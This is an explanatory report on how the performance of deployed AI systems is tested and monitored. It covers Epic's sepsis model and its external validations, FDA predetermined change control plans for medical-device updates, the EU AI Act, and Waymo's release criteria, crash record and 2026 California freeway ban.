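Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic told them the model's "area under the curve" was between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

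Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

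The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it caught. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. This may be the most useful figure for a hospital, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics adds little.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The Michigan result does cover only one hospital system and one alert setting. But if the model needs local tuning to work, Epic's own figures weren't good evidence for a hospital that hadn't done any. Each hospital needed to test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

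In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model's scores apparently reflected signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that monitored the model using scores from the whole stay would have seen a good result even though the model gave almost no early warning.

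Monitoring exposed a different problem in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%, although the software hadn't changed. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since hospitals had postponed planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but a count of alerts can't show how many were.

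The University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off in April 2020 without waiting to find out, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The committee could do this because the hospital had already given it the authority.

In 2022, Epic changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it, as the health news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Local training deals with the Michigan researchers' main concern, but it produces a different model at each hospital, and each one needs its own test.

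### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, the FDA normally requires a new application when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then release the updates described in the plan without applying again.

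FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what the maker will change, why and how often, whether the change applies everywhere or only at certain hospitals, and whether software will make it automatically.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, release the update and tell users about it.
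- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

FDA's current edition, from August 2025, has the same three parts. It also covers when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

FDA recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the maker can test. If an update fails its criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an approved plan may be selling an illegal device, which FDA can have seized.

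One of FDA's invented examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The maker can release a retrained version that meets both conditions without a new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan has no test for predictions.

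FDA also recommends comparing each update with both the previous version and the original. If updates were compared only with the previous version, and each could be two percentage points less sensitive, five updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 92% to 82% without failing any comparison.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a plan in use for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated software had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device. The developers also had to show that no subgroup did worse by more than an allowed margin.

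Most makers don't use these plans. Of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, 15 of them in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a later study also found low use and called it a "missed opportunity". That may be too harsh, since some makers have no updates planned and others may prefer to apply for each update. The counts also don't show whether devices with plans perform better in hospitals.

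The plans also have weaknesses. Suppose a maker retrains its model every month and each new version is only just at the threshold. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes within a year is 46%. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that testing one retrained version doesn't show how the next will perform, and proposes that developers report how often their training method produces a version that fails. FDA doesn't explicitly ask for that figure.

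A change control plan covers changes the maker makes to the software, not changes in the patients. A new disease could make the software useless, much as COVID-19 disrupted the sepsis model, and the plan wouldn't apply because the maker had changed nothing. FDA's guidance asks whether the maker has a plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why monitoring isn't necessary.

Generative AI makes this harder. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked how to evaluate devices that use it before release and monitor them afterwards. Some makers use one AI model to grade another, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on the plans sets no standard for how good the grader must be. The paper proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected by an AI grader.

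Other regulators are taking up the idea. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the provider defined in its first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting predetermined change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that FDA's priorities for 2026 include finishing guidance on these plans for all medical devices.

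The housing office could put a short version in its contract. The supplier would list the updates it expects to make, run the office's test on each one before release, and keep the old version of the system ready in case an update fails.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, faces the same problem on the road, where each new release of its driving software could behave differently from the last. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out 12 criteria for approving a release, based on the company's experience. They include:

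- sound engineering, including system safety, cybersecurity, and verification and validation
- avoiding collisions in staged and simulated conflicts
- the predicted risk of collisions, with separate attention to the most severe ones
- obeying the rules of the road
- behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people
- not blocking traffic
- managing known risks and responding to problems in the field

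The criteria are broad enough to stop a release whose cars rarely crash but often block fire engines. But the paper describes methods and doesn't publish the thresholds Waymo's software must meet, so outsiders can't check whether a given release passed or how close it came to failing.

Waymo has published results for some of the tests. In a 2022 study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated real fatal crashes and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided 75% of the collisions, while a computer model of a sober human driver who never looks away from the danger avoided 62.5%. The model is a demanding benchmark, since many real drivers are tired or looking at their phones. But crash reconstructions test only situations that have already happened to human drivers, and driverless cars can make mistakes that people rarely do.

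### A strong average and a freeway ban

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. The company calculated that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but others can check much of it because companies must report driverless crashes to the US road safety regulator, which publishes the reports.

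On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

The average and the failure can both be real. The 82% figure is based on injury crashes, so a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nothing doesn't affect it. The figure is also weak evidence about freeway driving. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets.

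| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crashes | The software handles known dangers at least as well as an attentive driver. | Situations that nobody thought to simulate |
| Injury crashes over 270 million miles | Past releases caused or suffered fewer injury crashes on average, on the roads they used. | Deaths, rare situations, new kinds of road and the next release |
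| The cars in the construction closure | The software can fail to recognise or respect a closure. | How often it fails, without a count of the closures that cars handled correctly |
| A software fix | The company has changed something. | Whether the change works on the road |

The last row matters because a fix can fail. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district counted 19 cases by late November, five of them after Waymo had updated the software to solve the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December. It issued two more safety recalls in November 2026, and one of them still had no fix by the end of the month, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

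California banned Waymo's cars only from freeways, the kind of road where the failure happened. A week later, the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. If they really are much safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban puts every passenger who switches to an ordinary taxi at more risk. That would be a strong argument against banning the cars from all roads, but there was less evidence that they were safe on freeways than on city streets. A car that drives around a police line could hit road workers, and a record of few crashes elsewhere doesn't show how likely that is.

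The state and Waymo could agree in advance on what would end the ban. By the rule for failure-free trials, 299 staged closures without a mistake would give 95% confidence that the cars fail at fewer than one closure in 100. The closures would have to vary as much as real ones do, with missing cones, night work and police officers waving traffic through.
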